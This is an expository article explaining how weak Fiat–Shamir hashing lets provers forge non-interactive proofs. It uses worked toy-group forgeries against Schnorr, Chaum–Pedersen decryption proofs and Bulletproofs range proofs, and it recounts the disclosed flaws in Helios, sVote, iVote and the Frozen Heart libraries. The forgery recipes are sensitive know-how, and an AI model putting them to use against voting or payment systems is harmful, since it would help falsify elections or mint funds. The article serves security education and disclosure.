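# Weak Fiat–Shamir transformations and the breaking of non-interactive proofs

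## Non-interactive proofs and the Fiat–Shamir transform

A non-interactive proof is a file that anyone can check to confirm a claim about a computation or a secret. Many digital signatures are non-interactive proofs. Some electronic voting systems publish these proofs to show that they counted the votes correctly, and blockchains use them so that thousands of computers can accept a result without redoing the work. A state could also give one to a treaty partner as evidence that it had kept an agreement. Most non-interactive proofs are derived from interactive protocols, in which a verifier sends random questions to a prover. The Fiat–Shamir transform, which dates from 1986, removes the interaction by computing the questions with a hash function, a fixed public algorithm that maps any input to a short, random-looking output. How much a proof can establish therefore depends on how well the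 hash function replaces the verifier's random questions.

The prover makes a claim, and the verifier checks it. The statement is everything public that the claim is about. For a proof about a computation, it includes the program, its public inputs and the claimed output. The witness is the private data that makes the statement true, such as a secret key or the weights of a machine-learning model. A proof system is complete if an honest prover with a valid witness convinces the verifier, and sound if no prover can convince the verifier of a false statement except with negligible probability. A cheating prover can answer the verifier's random question only by luck, and the probability of doing so is the soundness error.

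Soundness is too weak for some claims. Attema, Fehr and colleagues (2026), in *The Fiat–Shamir Transformation of (Γ1, . . . , Γμ)-Special-Sound Interactive Proofs*, give the example of a prover who claims to know two inputs with the same hash. Such a pair always exists when the inputs can be longer than the output, so proving that one exists does not show that the prover knows it. For such claims, cryptographers require knowledge soundness, which means that an efficient procedure can extract the witness from any prover who convinces the verifier often enough, by running that prover repeatedly from chosen points.

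### Schnorr's proof in small numbers

Claus Schnorr's identification protocol does all of this in three messages. *How Not to Prove Yourself* (Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi, 2012) uses it as its first example, and the paper's notation also works with numbers small enough to check by hand.

This example uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The successive powers of g = 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which the list repeats. These eleven numbers form a group of order 11, so exponents of 2 can be reduced modulo 11. The prover's secret is x = 3, and its public key is X = 2³ = 8. The prover claims to know the exponent that turns 2 into 8. Finding that exponent from X alone is the discrete logarithm problem. It is easy here because the list has only eleven entries, but in a well-chosen group with around 2²⁵⁶ elements, no known method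 can solve it on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time.

The prover picks a random number a = 7 and sends A = 2⁷ = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. This message is a commitment, a short value that fixes hidden data so that the prover cannot change it later. Here, 13 corresponds to the exponent 7 and no other. The verifier answers with a random challenge, such as c = 3. The prover returns f = a + c·x = 7 + 3·3 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11. The verifier checks that gᶠ equals A·Xᶜ modulo 23. The left side is 2⁵ = 32, which reduces to 9. On the right, 8³ = 512 reduces to 6, and 13·6 = 78 also reduces to 9. The two sides agree because both are 2 raised to the power a + c·x. The random a masks the secret, so the verifier learns nothing about x from f.

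This exchange is convincing because anyone who can answer two different challenges for the same commitment can compute x. Suppose the verifier had sent c = 4 in reply to the same A. The correct response would have been 7 + 4·3 = 19, or 8 modulo 11. The two responses differ by 8 − 5 = 3 and the challenges differ by 1, so the secret is 3/1 = 3. This property is called special soundness. It means that a prover who doesn't know x can be ready for at most one of the eleven possible challenges, so the chance of cheating successfully is one in eleven in the toy group and about one in 2²⁵⁶ in a real one.

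To use that one chance, the cheating prover has to work backwards. It guesses that the challenge will be 3, picks the response 5, and solves the verifier's equation for the commitment, A = 9/6, which is 13 modulo 23. Because it must send A before it learns c, it passes the check only if its guess was right. If it learned c first, it could choose A to fit and pass without knowing x.

### From a conversation to a file

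Because of the same backwards calculation, a recording of the conversation proves nothing to outsiders. Fiat and Shamir, in *How To Prove Yourself*, pointed out that the verifier in an identification scheme can make up a credible transcript by choosing both the questions and the answers. A judge who receives the numbers 13, 3 and 5 cannot tell whether a prover who knew x ever took part. Each new verifier would have to challenge the prover directly, and the prover would have to be online and willing to reply. This is inconvenient for a blockchain and unworkable for someone who wants to check a claim ten years later.

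Fiat and Shamir observed that the verifier's random values carry no information and matter only because the prover cannot predict them. In Schnorr's protocol, too, the verifier holds no secrets and sends only random values, in the open. Cryptographers call such a protocol public-coin. A public function can take over the verifier's part, provided that its outputs are as unpredictable as coin flips.

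In the Fiat–Shamir version of Schnorr's proof, the prover computes A as before, then computes the challenge itself as c = H(X, A), where H is the hash function. Suppose that H applied to 8 and 13 gives 3. The prover computes f = 5 and publishes the pair (c, f) = (3, 5). A checker divides 2⁵ by 8³ to recover A = 13, hashes 8 and 13, and confirms that the result is 3. Checkers don't need to interact with the prover, and they all get the same result. As in the interactive version, the prover must choose A before learning c, because changing A afterwards gives a different c. If the prover also includes a message in the input to the hash, the pair becomes a digital signature on that message, which is the use Fiat and Shamir intended.

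Proofs about long computations usually take more than one question. The prover sends a first message, receives a challenge, sends a second message that depends on it, and so on, sometimes for dozens of rounds. The transform then works on a transcript, the running record of the statement and the messages so far. If the prover's messages are a₁, a₂, a₃, the challenges are

c₁ = H(statement, a₁)

c₂ = H(statement, a₁, a₂)

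c₃ = H(statement, a₁, a₂, a₃)

and the proof file consists of the prover's messages. The checker recomputes each challenge in turn and applies the original verifier's tests. Software often takes a shortcut and hashes the previous challenge together with whatever the prover has sent since. Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov, in *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild*, recommend this kind of chaining, since each challenge then depends on all the earlier rounds through the one before it.

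### What the random oracle model proves

Fiat and Shamir sketched a security proof that treated their function as truly random. This assumption was later formalized as the random oracle model. In this model, all parties, including cheating provers, can evaluate the hash function only by sending inputs to an oracle, which returns a fresh random value for each new input and repeats its earlier answer for an old one.

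Pointcheval and Stern (1996), in *Security Proofs for Signature Schemes*, proved that a program that forges Schnorr signatures with non-negligible probability can be used to compute discrete logarithms. The program must have queried the oracle on the message and commitment in its forgery, because otherwise it could have matched the challenge only by luck. Suppose the program is run again with the same internal randomness and the same oracle answers before that query, but with fresh random answers from that query onward. Their forking lemma shows that this replay yields, with non-negligible probability, a second forgery with the same commitment and a different challenge. The secret can then be computed from the two responses, as it was from 5 and 8 above. The result holds even if the forger can first obtain genuine signatures on any messages it chooses, because whoever runs the experiment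 can produce them without the key by choosing the challenge and response, solving for the commitment, and setting the oracle's answer to match.

The theorem reduces one hard problem to another, assuming that the hash is an oracle. The experimenter must see every question the forger asks and be free to change the answers, which nobody can do with SHA-256, a standard hash function whose code is public and whose outputs are fixed. In the full version of their work, *Security Arguments for Digital Signatures and Blind Signatures*, Pointcheval and Stern (2000) call results in the model "arguments" and present them as support for the overall design of a scheme, provided that the hash function has no weakness. Such an argument still rules out any forgery that treats the hash as a sealed box, but it leaves open forgeries that exploit how a particular hash function works.

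### Retrying offline

Even with a perfect random oracle, the Fiat–Shamir transform lets a cheating prover retry in secret. In an interactive proof, the prover must commit before it receives the challenge, and the verifier sees any failed attempt. When the challenge comes from a hash, the prover can compute a commitment, check the resulting challenge, and start again as many times as its computing power allows, without the verifier seeing the failures.

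Fiat and Shamir thought a cheating probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, was enough for identification in person, because nobody would present a forged passport at an airport with so small a chance of success. They suggested 2⁻³⁰ for national security, since an adversary who tried 1,000 times a day could expect one success in about 3,000 years. For signatures they raised the exponent from 20 to at least 72, because a forger can check in advance whether a signature will pass and keep trying until one does.

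Nguyen and colleagues likewise note that in present-day software, forging a proof can become very practical once a flaw raises the soundness error to 2⁻³². At one live attempt per second, 2³² attempts take about 136 years, but a machine testing a million per second offline finishes in 72 minutes. At a soundness error of 2⁻¹²⁸, a common design target, 2¹²⁸ attempts would take on the order of 10¹⁹ years even at a trillion per second. Designers can therefore allow for offline retrying, as long as they know the true soundness error.

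Security is harder to estimate for proofs with many rounds, because the prover can also retry from the middle of a proof. Nguyen and colleagues consider a simple proof with a one-bit challenge, which a cheating prover passes half the time, repeated in sequence. If the proof is run interactively 128 times, the prover passes every round with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. With Fiat–Shamir, the prover can retry each round offline until it gets a favorable challenge, then move on to the next. This takes two tries per round on average, so a forgery takes around 256 hashes, even if every hash covers the full transcript. They suggest running the repetitions in parallel instead and deriving all 128 challenge bits from one hash, so that the prover needs all of them to be favorable in the same try.

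Let κ be the knowledge error of the interactive proof, roughly the probability that someone without a witness gets through, let μ be the number of challenges, and let Q be the number of hashes a cheating prover can compute. As Attema and colleagues explain, the error after the transform can be as large as about Q^μ·κ. They prove a much better bound, (Q + 1)·κ, for a broad class of protocols that includes many proofs built from hash-based commitments. Earlier work had established it for a narrower class that includes Bulletproofs, a family of short proofs. With κ = 2⁻¹²⁸, two challenges and 2⁶⁰ hashes, the general estimate is 2⁻⁸, or one in 256, and the better bound is about 2⁻⁶⁸. The bound is better because, in a typical protocol of the broad class, a cheating prover needs a lucky challenge in only one round, and κ already includes that chance, so the prover gains nothing by collecting lucky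 rounds one by one.

### Who chooses the statement

The distinction between non-adaptive and adaptive soundness barely matters in interactive proofs but is very important in non-interactive ones. Non-adaptive soundness covers a prover who tries to prove a false statement fixed in advance, while adaptive soundness covers a prover who picks the statement after learning the system's parameters and the hash function. In an interactive proof, the statement is fixed before the verifier draws its challenge, so being able to choose the statement helps the prover little. When the challenge comes from a hash, the prover can compute challenges first and choose a statement afterwards, unless the hash input includes the statement.

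Signatures are the easy case because the signer's public key exists before any forger starts work, and a forgery has to verify under that key. Pointcheval and Stern's theorem covers this situation, and Bernhard and colleagues agree that hashing the commitment alone, without the key, is safe there. In a proof about a computation, however, the prover normally supplies the claimed output, often some of the public inputs, and sometimes the program as well. It also knows the hash function before choosing any of them, since the function is a published standard. Non-adaptive soundness guarantees little against a prover with that much freedom, so stored proofs of computation should be adaptively sound.

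Bernhard and colleagues call the transform strong when the hash covers both the statement and the commitment. They prove a theorem, again in the random oracle model, about applying the strong transform to three-message proofs like Schnorr's. The theorem covers protocols with special soundness, a very large set of possible challenges, and a first message that anyone can simulate by working backwards. An extractor can recover the witnesses from the resulting proofs, even when the prover chooses its statements adaptively and has already seen simulated proofs of other statements, some of them false.

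### The two conditions

Given an interactive protocol whose soundness error is small enough to withstand repeated attempts, the transform needs two more things. The first is complete hashing, which means that the hash producing each challenge must cover everything the prover could still change, including the public parameters, the whole statement and every earlier message. A short hash of a large program can stand in for the program itself. Nguyen and colleagues add that the encoding must be uniquely decodable, because software that just concatenates its inputs will hash the pair "12" and "3" to the same value as "1" and "23". The weak transform doesn't hash completely because it leaves out some or all of the statement. A programmer can find and repair this omission by comparing the code with the protocol.

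The other condition is that the hash behaves randomly for the statement being proved, and no such comparison can show whether it does. A real hash function is a short public program, so a prover who chooses the statement can choose one about a computation that includes that program. This is impossible in the random oracle model, because a random oracle has no code for a statement to describe.

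## Weak hashing and how it broke election proofs

For a three-message proof like Schnorr's, complete hashing means hashing both the statement Y and the commitment A. Bernhard and colleagues define the weak and strong transforms by how the prover computes the challenge c:

weak: c = H(A)

strong: c = H(Y, A)

In both versions, the proof is the pair (c, f), and the checker verifies it as before. Honest proofs pass either way, so software that uses the weak version works normally until somebody tries to cheat.

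Hashing A stops a cheating prover from solving the verifier's equation for A after it learns c. But the weak transform lets the prover change the statement after it learns c, so it can solve the equation for the statement instead.

### Solving for the key

In the group of order 11 used earlier, with g = 2, suppose a forger picks A = 13 without knowing its exponent, as would happen with a random element of a large group, and suppose H(13) = 4. The forger picks any response, say f = 9, and looks for a key X such that 2⁹ = 13·X⁴ modulo 23. Since 2⁹ is 6, and 6/13 is 4, X⁴ must be 4. Dividing an exponent by 4 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying it by 3, so X = 4³ = 64, which is 18. The pair (4, 9) is a valid weak proof of knowledge of the exponent of 18, even though the forger doesn't know it.

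Bernhard and colleagues use this forgery to show that weak Schnorr proofs with a freely chosen key have no efficient extractor unless discrete logarithms are easy to compute. An extractor that recovered x from the forger would also reveal the exponent of A, which is f − c·x. Because the forger can start from any A, the extractor would solve the discrete logarithm problem.

The same trick does not work against signatures, because the forger cannot choose the key. If X is fixed at 8, for example, choosing A also fixes c, and the forger has to find an f for which 2ᶠ = A·8ᶜ, which is again a discrete logarithm problem. The trick is dangerous when the prover supplies the key together with the proof. *Serving up zero-knowledge proofs*, a blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that a forger can use somebody else's public key as A and get valid proofs for new keys related to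 it.

### A false proof of decryption

Every number in the group has an exponent, so the forger in the Schnorr example lies only about knowing it. The same method can also forge a proof that a ciphertext was decrypted correctly when it was not.

Many voting systems use ElGamal encryption. The election authority has a private key x and publishes X = gˣ. To encrypt a number m, a voter picks a random r and publishes R = gʳ and S = gᵐ·Xʳ. The authority computes the decryption factor T = Rˣ, which equals Xʳ. Dividing S by T leaves gᵐ, and since m is a count of votes, anyone can find it by trying small exponents. The authority therefore only has to prove that T is correct, meaning that T = Rˣ for the same x that satisfies X = gˣ.

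David Chaum and Torben Pedersen devised a proof of this in 1992. It consists of two Schnorr proofs that share a challenge and a response. The prover picks a random a, computes A = gᵃ and B = Rᵃ, obtains the challenge c, and returns the response f = a + c·x. The checker confirms that gᶠ = A·Xᶜ and that Rᶠ = B·Tᶜ.

Let x = 3 and X = 8, and suppose the ciphertext holds two votes with r = 4, so that R = 2⁴ = 16 and S = 2²·8⁴ = 8. The true factor is T = 16³ = 2, and S/T = 4 = 2², which is two votes. A cheating authority picks a = 1, so A = 2. An honest B would be 16, but it uses B = 4. Under the weak transform the challenge depends only on A and B. Suppose that H(2, 4) = 5. The response is f = 1 + 5·3 = 16, or 5 modulo 11. The authority then solves the second equation for the factor:

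T = (Rᶠ/B)^(1/c) = (16⁵/4)^(1/5) = 13⁹ = 3

Both checks pass. In the check on the key, 2⁵ and 2·8⁵ are both 9. In the check on the factor, 16⁵ and 4·3⁵ are both 6. But 3 is 16², while the true factor is 16³. A checker who divides S by 3 gets 18, which is 2⁶, and reads the result as six votes instead of two.

The strong transform prevents this by hashing T, so any change to T changes c. How much the hash must cover depends on what the prover can choose. Chaum and Pedersen's version hashed R, T and the two commitments but not the key X. Bernhard and colleagues point out that this is unsound if the prover can also choose X while making the proof.

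### Why the authority is the prover to worry about

Verifiable voting systems exist so that voters don't have to trust the people who run an election. The officials who hold the decryption key, usually called trustees, publish proofs that they counted correctly. They also have the means to change the result, and may have a motive. They generate the public key and publish the decryption factors, and whoever runs the server often supplies the software that encrypts the votes. Elections are therefore an instructive test of the weak transform, because the prover controls much of the statement being proved as part of the normal procedure.

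Helios, which Ben Adida introduced in 2008, is a web-based system of this kind. The Université catholique de Louvain used it to elect its president, Princeton's undergraduates their student government, and the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) its board. For each candidate, a Helios voter encrypts a 0 or a 1 and attaches a proof that the ciphertext contains one of those two values. The ballots go on a public bulletin board. Multiplying the ciphertexts gives an encryption of the total, so in an honest count the trustees decrypt only totals. Bernhard and colleagues found that Helios used the weak transform for all its proofs, and they successfully tested their attacks on the live system.

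### What cheaters could do in Helios

In the simplest attack, one malicious trustee blocks the count by publishing a wrong factor with a forged proof, as in the example above. In that example's small group, the wrong result still looked like a vote count, but in a real group it is an essentially random exponent, far too large to find by trial. The election then has no result, and nobody can tell which trustee was responsible. A voter without any part of the private key could also block the count by encrypting a random value and "proving" that it was 0 or 1. The known way of doing this left a zero in the proof that an auditor could notice, although Helios's own verifier accepted the proof.

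Colluding trustees could also stuff a single ballot. The proof that a ciphertext holds 0 or 1 combines two Chaum–Pedersen proofs, one for each possibility. An honest voter can answer only one of them truthfully and fakes the other by choosing its challenge in advance. The two partial challenges, c₀ and c₁, must add up to the hash c, so the voter can choose only one of them freely. If the ciphertext holds some other number of votes m, both proofs are false. For given commitments, each then passes for exactly one value of its partial challenge:

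c₀ = (a₀·x − b₀)/m

c₁ = (b₁ − a₁·x)/(1 − m)

Here a₀, b₀, a₁ and b₁ are the exponents of the four commitments. For an arbitrary key, c₀ and c₁ would almost never add up to c. But the weak hash covers only the commitments, so trustees who have not yet published a key can compute c and then solve c₀ + c₁ = c for x. In the small group, with commitment exponents 1, 2, 3 and 4, a hash of 7 and m = 5, the solution is x = 10, which gives c₀ = 6 and c₁ = 1. The trustees publish 2¹⁰ = 12 as the election key. Later, an accomplice casts a ballot with five votes for one candidate, along with a proof that it contains at most one, and the proof passes verification.

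For this attack, the trustees must control the whole private key, plan the fraud before the election opens, and have an accomplice cast the ballot. The number m can be negative, which takes votes away from a candidate, and the forged proof looks the same as a regular one. The key depends on the hash in one proof, so the method does not easily extend to a second ciphertext in the same election. The attack is most dangerous in approval voting, where voters can support any number of candidates. If the rules limit how many candidates a voter can choose, the ballot carries an additional proof about its total, and the accomplice can at most give one candidate all the permitted votes or fake the additional proof to exceed the limit.

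The most powerful attack lets the trustees announce any result they like. They need to know the randomness that every voter used for encryption, and to control one voter who votes last. Before the election they fix a and b, which determine the commitments, the challenge and the response. Once everyone else has voted, they know the true total m′, and they choose the total m that they want to announce. The forged proof will pass if the randomness in the combined ciphertext is

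r = (b + c·(m′ − m))/a

In the decryption example, a = 1, b = 2 and c = 5. To announce six votes instead of two, the trustees need r = 2 + 5·(2 − 6) = −18, which is 4 modulo 11. This is the value of r that made R equal to 16 above. The last voter casts a valid ballot that encrypts 0, with a valid proof, using randomness that brings the sum to 4.

The attack requires knowing every voter's randomness, which is a strong assumption. But the Helios server sends voters the JavaScript that encrypts their ballots, and a dishonest operator could hide a function in it that reports the randomness back. Because of the weak transform, such a leak gives the trustees control of the result, though Bernhard and colleagues note that one would expect it to compromise only the voters' privacy.

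They also found an attack on voter privacy. Anyone could take another voter's ballot, mix in fresh randomness, adjust the proof to match, and submit the result as their own. In a small enough election, the extra copy could reveal how the first voter had voted. The altered ballot keeps the same challenge values, so a check for repeated hashes would catch it.

There is no sign that anyone used these attacks in a real election. Every known Helios election had produced a tally, and the 2010 IACR bulletin board contained no copied ballots. A single malformed ciphertext could not have changed the outcome of the 2010 IACR election or the Louvain presidential election, because both limited the number of choices. The 2011 IACR election used approval voting, so this argument does not rule out a changed outcome there. To settle such doubts, Bernhard and colleagues suggested that trustees could shuffle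 the encrypted ballots and decrypt them one by one, which would expose an overfull ballot immediately.

Their main recommendation was to add the missing elements to the hash. They proved that, with this change and a check for repeated ciphertexts, ballots stay private even if all but one of the trustees are dishonest. The proof uses the random oracle model and a standard assumption about the group. Later work on Belenios, another verifiable voting system, shows that checking only for the weak transform is not enough. Belenios did not use it, but *How to fake zero-knowledge proofs, again* describes a flaw that still let an attacker who controlled the voting server and the decryption trustees fake a proof.

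### A partial hash in the Swiss system

Seven years after the Helios paper, researchers found the same kind of flaw in sVote, an internet voting system intended for national votes. Scytl built the system and Swiss Post ran it. Four cantons had used version 1.0 since 2016. Version 2.1 was a candidate for use by the whole electorate, for which Swiss rules required "complete verifiability". Roughly, this meant that voters and auditors had to be able to detect any manipulation as long as at least one server-side component was honest.

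Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *How not to prove your election outcome*, reported in March 2019 that the proof of correct decryption was unsound. A fuller paper followed in 2020 from Haines, Lewis and colleagues, also called *How not to prove your election outcome*. In the notation used above, sVote computed its challenge from the key X, the factor T and the commitments A and B. It left out R, the first half of the ciphertext, and the generator g. Because the hash covered T, the Helios forgery would have failed. A cheater could still fix T in advance and solve for R:

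R = (B·Tᶜ)^(1/f)

In the small group with x = 3, take A = 2, T = 2 and B = 8, and suppose c is again 5. Then f is 5 and R is 18. Both checks pass, although the true factor for R = 18 is 18³ = 13.

The cheater could choose R even though the ciphertexts came from voters. sVote passed the votes through four servers, called mixers, each of which shuffled the ciphertexts, re-encrypted them with fresh randomness, and then partly decrypted its own output. A dishonest mixer could pick the fresh randomness so that a particular vote came out with the R it needed. To prove that it had shuffled correctly, it also needed to know the randomness in the voter's original ballot, which it could get from a compromised voting device or a poor random number generator. Lewis and colleagues did not consider this a strong assumption when the same company wrote the software for the voter's device and for the server.

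The mixer could not choose the contents of the altered vote. Votes in sVote were products of small prime numbers, one for each answer on the ballot, and a random number almost never has this form, so the forged decryption would turn a valid vote into nonsense. A mixer that knew the voters' randomness could also work out how they had voted and choose which votes to spoil. Lewis and colleagues supplied two forged decryption proofs that passed verification, but did not build the attack into the full sequence of shuffling and decryption.

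### The traces it would leave

A cheating mixer would leave invalid votes behind, but the election would still pass sVote's audit, which stored invalid votes in a separate file and confirmed that they were invalid. An alert auditor might wonder how these votes had got into the ballot box, since earlier checks should have rejected them. But an auditor who trusted the decryption proofs would look elsewhere for the cause. iTnews' *Second flaw found in Swiss e-voting system* quotes the researchers as saying that the cheater "would be exonerated by the 'proof'".

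Investigators might have identified the cheater by making all the mixers hand over their secret keys, but that could have exposed how people voted. In write-in races, nonsense votes would be little evidence of cheating, because voters can write nonsense themselves.

The same omission let a compromised voting device spoil a vote without help from any server. Swiss voters received a paper sheet by mail with a secret code for each possible answer. After voting online, they compared the codes on the screen with those on the sheet. The device sent the servers the encrypted vote, encrypted data from which they computed the codes, and proofs that the two matched. The challenge in one of these proofs did not depend on the encrypted vote. Malicious software could therefore prepare the code data for the voter's real choice, compute the challenge, and then solve for an encrypted vote that made the proof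 pass. The voter would see the right codes, but the vote would later decrypt to nonsense. The attack did not require anyone else's randomness, and it also affected the version already in use.

Scytl had produced a formal security proof for the system. Haines and colleagues observe that the decryption proof in that document appears to be correct, but that the protocol specification and the software contained a different one. The hashing also had the encoding error described earlier, because it joined numbers without marking where each one ended. The code base already contained a hash function that apparently avoided this problem, but the faulty proofs did not use it.

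A separate flaw in sVote's shuffle proof was worse in one respect, because it could let a mixer replace valid votes with other valid votes. It came from how the software generated its commitment parameters, so completing the Fiat–Shamir hash would not have fixed it.

### How the authorities responded

Swiss law required the source code to be public. Swiss Post released it on February 7, 2019, and invited hackers to attack the running system from February 25 to March 24. Swiss Post later said that the system had withstood attacks from over 3,000 hackers. The Federal Chancellery (2019) counted 16 findings from that test, all breaches of best practice that posed no major risk. Researchers found the unsound proofs by reading the code and specifications. The official terms for accessing the code restricted publication, so Lewis and colleagues worked from a copy circulating online and agreed on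 the timing of their disclosure with Swiss Post and the Chancellery.

On March 29, Swiss Post announced that it would not offer its system for the vote on May 19. In the announcement, carried in IPC's *Swiss Post temporarily suspends its e-voting system* (2019), the company acknowledged critical errors in the source code and promised to correct them and have independent experts review the result. According to Lewis, Pereira and Teague, in *Addendum to How not to prove your election outcome*, Swiss Post and Scytl confirmed the attack on the voter's device. The Chancellery opened a review of its licensing and certification procedures and said it had no indication that anyone had manipulated earlier votes. The known attacks based on the weak transform would have left invalid ballots in the count, which officials could look for. Six other cantons still used e-voting in May, on a system run by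 Geneva that did not have the flaw.

The Chancellery also commissioned three outside reports on the version already in use and published them on a page titled *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*. Swiss Post then retired that version, so it was unavailable for the national elections that autumn. In June 2019, the government ordered a redesign of the trials, partly to increase transparency and work more closely with academics. Independent experts began examining a revised system in July 2021. Three of them, Haines, Pereira and Teague, reported in *Running the Race* (2022) that the protocol was considerably improved but still incompletely specified. They also described an authentication flaw in which the software checked that a message had a valid signature but not whose signature it was.

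Swiss Post put the new system into use in June 2023, and voters cast 7,971 electronic votes with it in June 2024. Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the company's latest test found one high-risk issue and no critical ones. A week later, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral donne son feu vert aux essais de vote électronique* (2026), the government authorized the canton of Neuchâtel to join the trials from the November 2026 vote.

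The Australian state of New South Wales used the iVote system, for which Scytl had developed key components. When the decryption flaw became public in March 2019, the state's electoral commission said it was confident the problem was "not relevant to the iVote system". In Pursuit (2019), a University of Melbourne publication, the researchers replied that nobody could check this without seeing the source code, which was available only under very restrictive terms.

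The commission was wrong. That November, Computerworld's *Flaw in NSW's iVote platform confirmed by researcher* (2019) reported that Vanessa Teague had studied Scytl's description of the iVote protocol and found that the same attack worked after a slight modification. The flaw was in the version used for that year's state election, and it might have been harder to notice there than in Switzerland. A New South Wales ballot could rank more than 340 candidates, so there were an enormous number of possible valid votes, and Lewis and colleagues could not rule out that a randomly altered vote would look like a real one. The commission said there was no indication of interference in any iVote election and that it was installing a corrected proof from Scytl.

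## Frozen Heart: public inputs missing from Bulletproofs and PlonK

The omission that broke Helios and sVote also appeared in blockchain software, in proof systems far more complicated than Schnorr's. Trail of Bits' *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK*, published on April 13, 2022, lists seven open-source libraries that left public values out of their hashes. The company called the flaw Frozen Heart. "Frozen" stands for "FoRging Of ZEro kNowledge proofs" (a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the witness), and "Heart" refers to the Fiat–Shamir transform, which most zero-knowledge proof systems depend on.

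Trail of Bits had told the maintainers on March 18. By April 12, the day before publication, four of the seven libraries had a patch:

| Library | Maintainer | Proof system | Status on April 12, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| zk-paillier | ZenGo | Girault | patched |
| zkrp | ING Bank | Bulletproofs | deleted |
| ckb-zkp | SECBIT Labs | Bulletproofs | maintainer not reached |
| bulletproofs | Adjoint | Bulletproofs | maintainer not reached |
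| plonk | Dusk Network | PlonK | patched |
| SnarkJS | Iden3 | PlonK | patched |
| gnark | ConsenSys | PlonK | patched |

The company credited Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi for their earlier work on this kind of flaw and didn't claim to have discovered it. It was surprised that most cryptographers and security specialists seemed unaware of such a common flaw. It had already reported similar bugs to several clients. It also found many libraries that hashed correctly, most of them from teams that had their code audited.

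### An error in the paper

The three Bulletproofs libraries had followed the instructions in the paper that introduced the proof, *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2017). The paper described a very short interactive proof that a hidden number lies in a given range, and included a brief section on making it non-interactive. That section recommended hashing the prover's messages but left out the statement.

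The Bulletproofs paper first appeared in November 2017. Its authors had corrected it by April 12, 2022, and they added a note crediting Trail of Bits. For more than four years, a programmer who followed the paper exactly would have written an insecure library. MITRE's *CVE-2022-29566* (2022), an entry in the standard public catalog of software vulnerabilities, therefore attributes the fault to the paper and lists no affected programs.

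The PlonK paper did not contain this error. It told implementers to hash the "transcript" but explained the term elsewhere, and the developers of three libraries took it to include less than was intended.

### Why hidden amounts need a range proof

Bulletproofs are mainly useful for confidential transactions, which are cryptocurrency payments that hide the amounts. Each coin is a Pedersen commitment to its value v:

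V = gᵛ·h^γ

Here γ is a random number that hides v, and h is a second generator of the group. Nobody can be allowed to know which power of g equals h, because anyone who did could open the same commitment to different values.

Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, so anyone can check that a payment's inputs and outputs balance without learning any of the amounts. But the sums only have to agree modulo the order of the group. In the group of order 11 used earlier, a cheater could spend a coin worth 1 and create two coins worth 5 and 7, because 5 + 7 = 12, which equals 1 modulo 11.

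A range proof prevents this. If every coin in the small group must be worth between 0 and 3, neither 5 nor 7 is allowed. Real systems typically limit values to 64 bits in a group whose order has about 256 bits, so no realistic number of coins can have a total large enough to wrap around. In September 2026, an attacker used an unrelated caching bug to bypass the Liquid Network's range check and, according to CertiK's *Liquid Network Incident Analysis* (2026), created tokens worth $318.7 million.

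### How a Bulletproof checks the range

To prove that v lies between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1, the prover writes v as n binary digits d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, starting with the least significant. For each digit, it computes eᵢ = dᵢ − 1. The product dᵢ·eᵢ is zero only if dᵢ is 0 or 1. The prover therefore has to show that all these products are zero, that each eᵢ equals dᵢ − 1, and that the digits add up to v when weighted by 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹.

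The interactive proof does this in five steps.

1. The prover sends A, a commitment to the two lists of digits, and S, a commitment to random numbers that will mask them.

2. The verifier sends random challenges y and z, which serve to merge all the conditions into one equation:

 t₀ = z²·v + δ

On the left, t₀ is the sum of the products (dᵢ − z)·(yⁱ⁻¹·(eᵢ + z) + z²·2ⁱ⁻¹). On the right, δ is a number that anyone can compute from y and z. If any condition fails, this equation also fails, except with negligible probability.

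3. Revealing the factors of those products would reveal the digits, so the prover adds the masks, each multiplied by a variable X. The sum of products then becomes a polynomial, t(X) = t₀ + t₁·X + t₂·X². The prover sends T₁ and T₂, which are Pedersen commitments to t₁ and t₂.

4. The verifier sends a third challenge, x. The prover returns the masked factors at X = x, the sum of their products t̂ = t(x), and a number τ that combines the randomness from V, T₁ and T₂.

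5. The verifier checks that the masked factors match A and S and that they give t̂. It then checks that t̂ is consistent with the coin:

 g^t̂·h^τ = V^(z²)·g^δ·T₁^x·T₂^(x²)

Comparing the powers of g on both sides gives t̂ = z²·v + δ + t₁·x + t₂·x². The powers of h match because of how the prover computes τ.

Bünz and colleagues remark that the verifier uses V only in this last equation. The rest of the proof is about the digits inside A. The link between those digits and the actual coin depends on this check and on the prover choosing V before it sees the challenges.

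### Solving for the coin

The original paper recommended these hashes for y and z, and its description implies the one for x:

y = H(A, S)

z = H(A, S, y)

x = H(A, S, y, z, T₁, T₂)

In the vulnerable version of Bulletproofs, none of the Fiat–Shamir challenges depends on V, the commitment to the number being proved in range. Trail of Bits' *The Frozen Heart vulnerability in Bulletproofs* shows how a forger can exploit this. The forger starts from an honest proof for a number in the range but commits to incorrect values of t₁ and t₂. Once the challenges are fixed, the forger solves the verification equation for a different number and uses a commitment to that number as V.

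The forgery in the small group uses two binary digits, so the range is 0 to 3. The forger starts with v = 3, so both digits are 1 and both eᵢ are 0. Suppose the hashes give y = 3 and z = 2. The two products are −1·6 and −1·14, so t₀ = −20, which is 2 modulo 11. With δ = 1, the merged equation holds, since 4·3 + 1 = 13 is also 2 modulo 11. Suppose the forger's masks make the whole polynomial t(X) = 2 + 6X + 9X².

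An honest prover would now commit to 6 and 9. The forger puts 5 in T₁ instead of 6. It hashes the transcript and gets, say, x = 5. Its masked factors are all genuine, so it has to report the true value t̂ = 2 + 6·5 + 9·25 = 257, or 4. The verifier, however, will work with the false 5 in T₁, so the check on the powers of g becomes

4 = 4·v + 1 + 5·5 + 9·25

The old value v = 3 no longer satisfies this equation, but v = 7 does. The forger publishes g⁷·h^γ as its coin, with the same γ as before. The proof passes, although 7 is outside the range.

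In general, if the forger commits to t₁′ and t₂′ in place of t₁ and t₂, the new coin has the value

v′ = v + ((t₁ − t₁′)·x + (t₂ − t₂′)·x²)/z²

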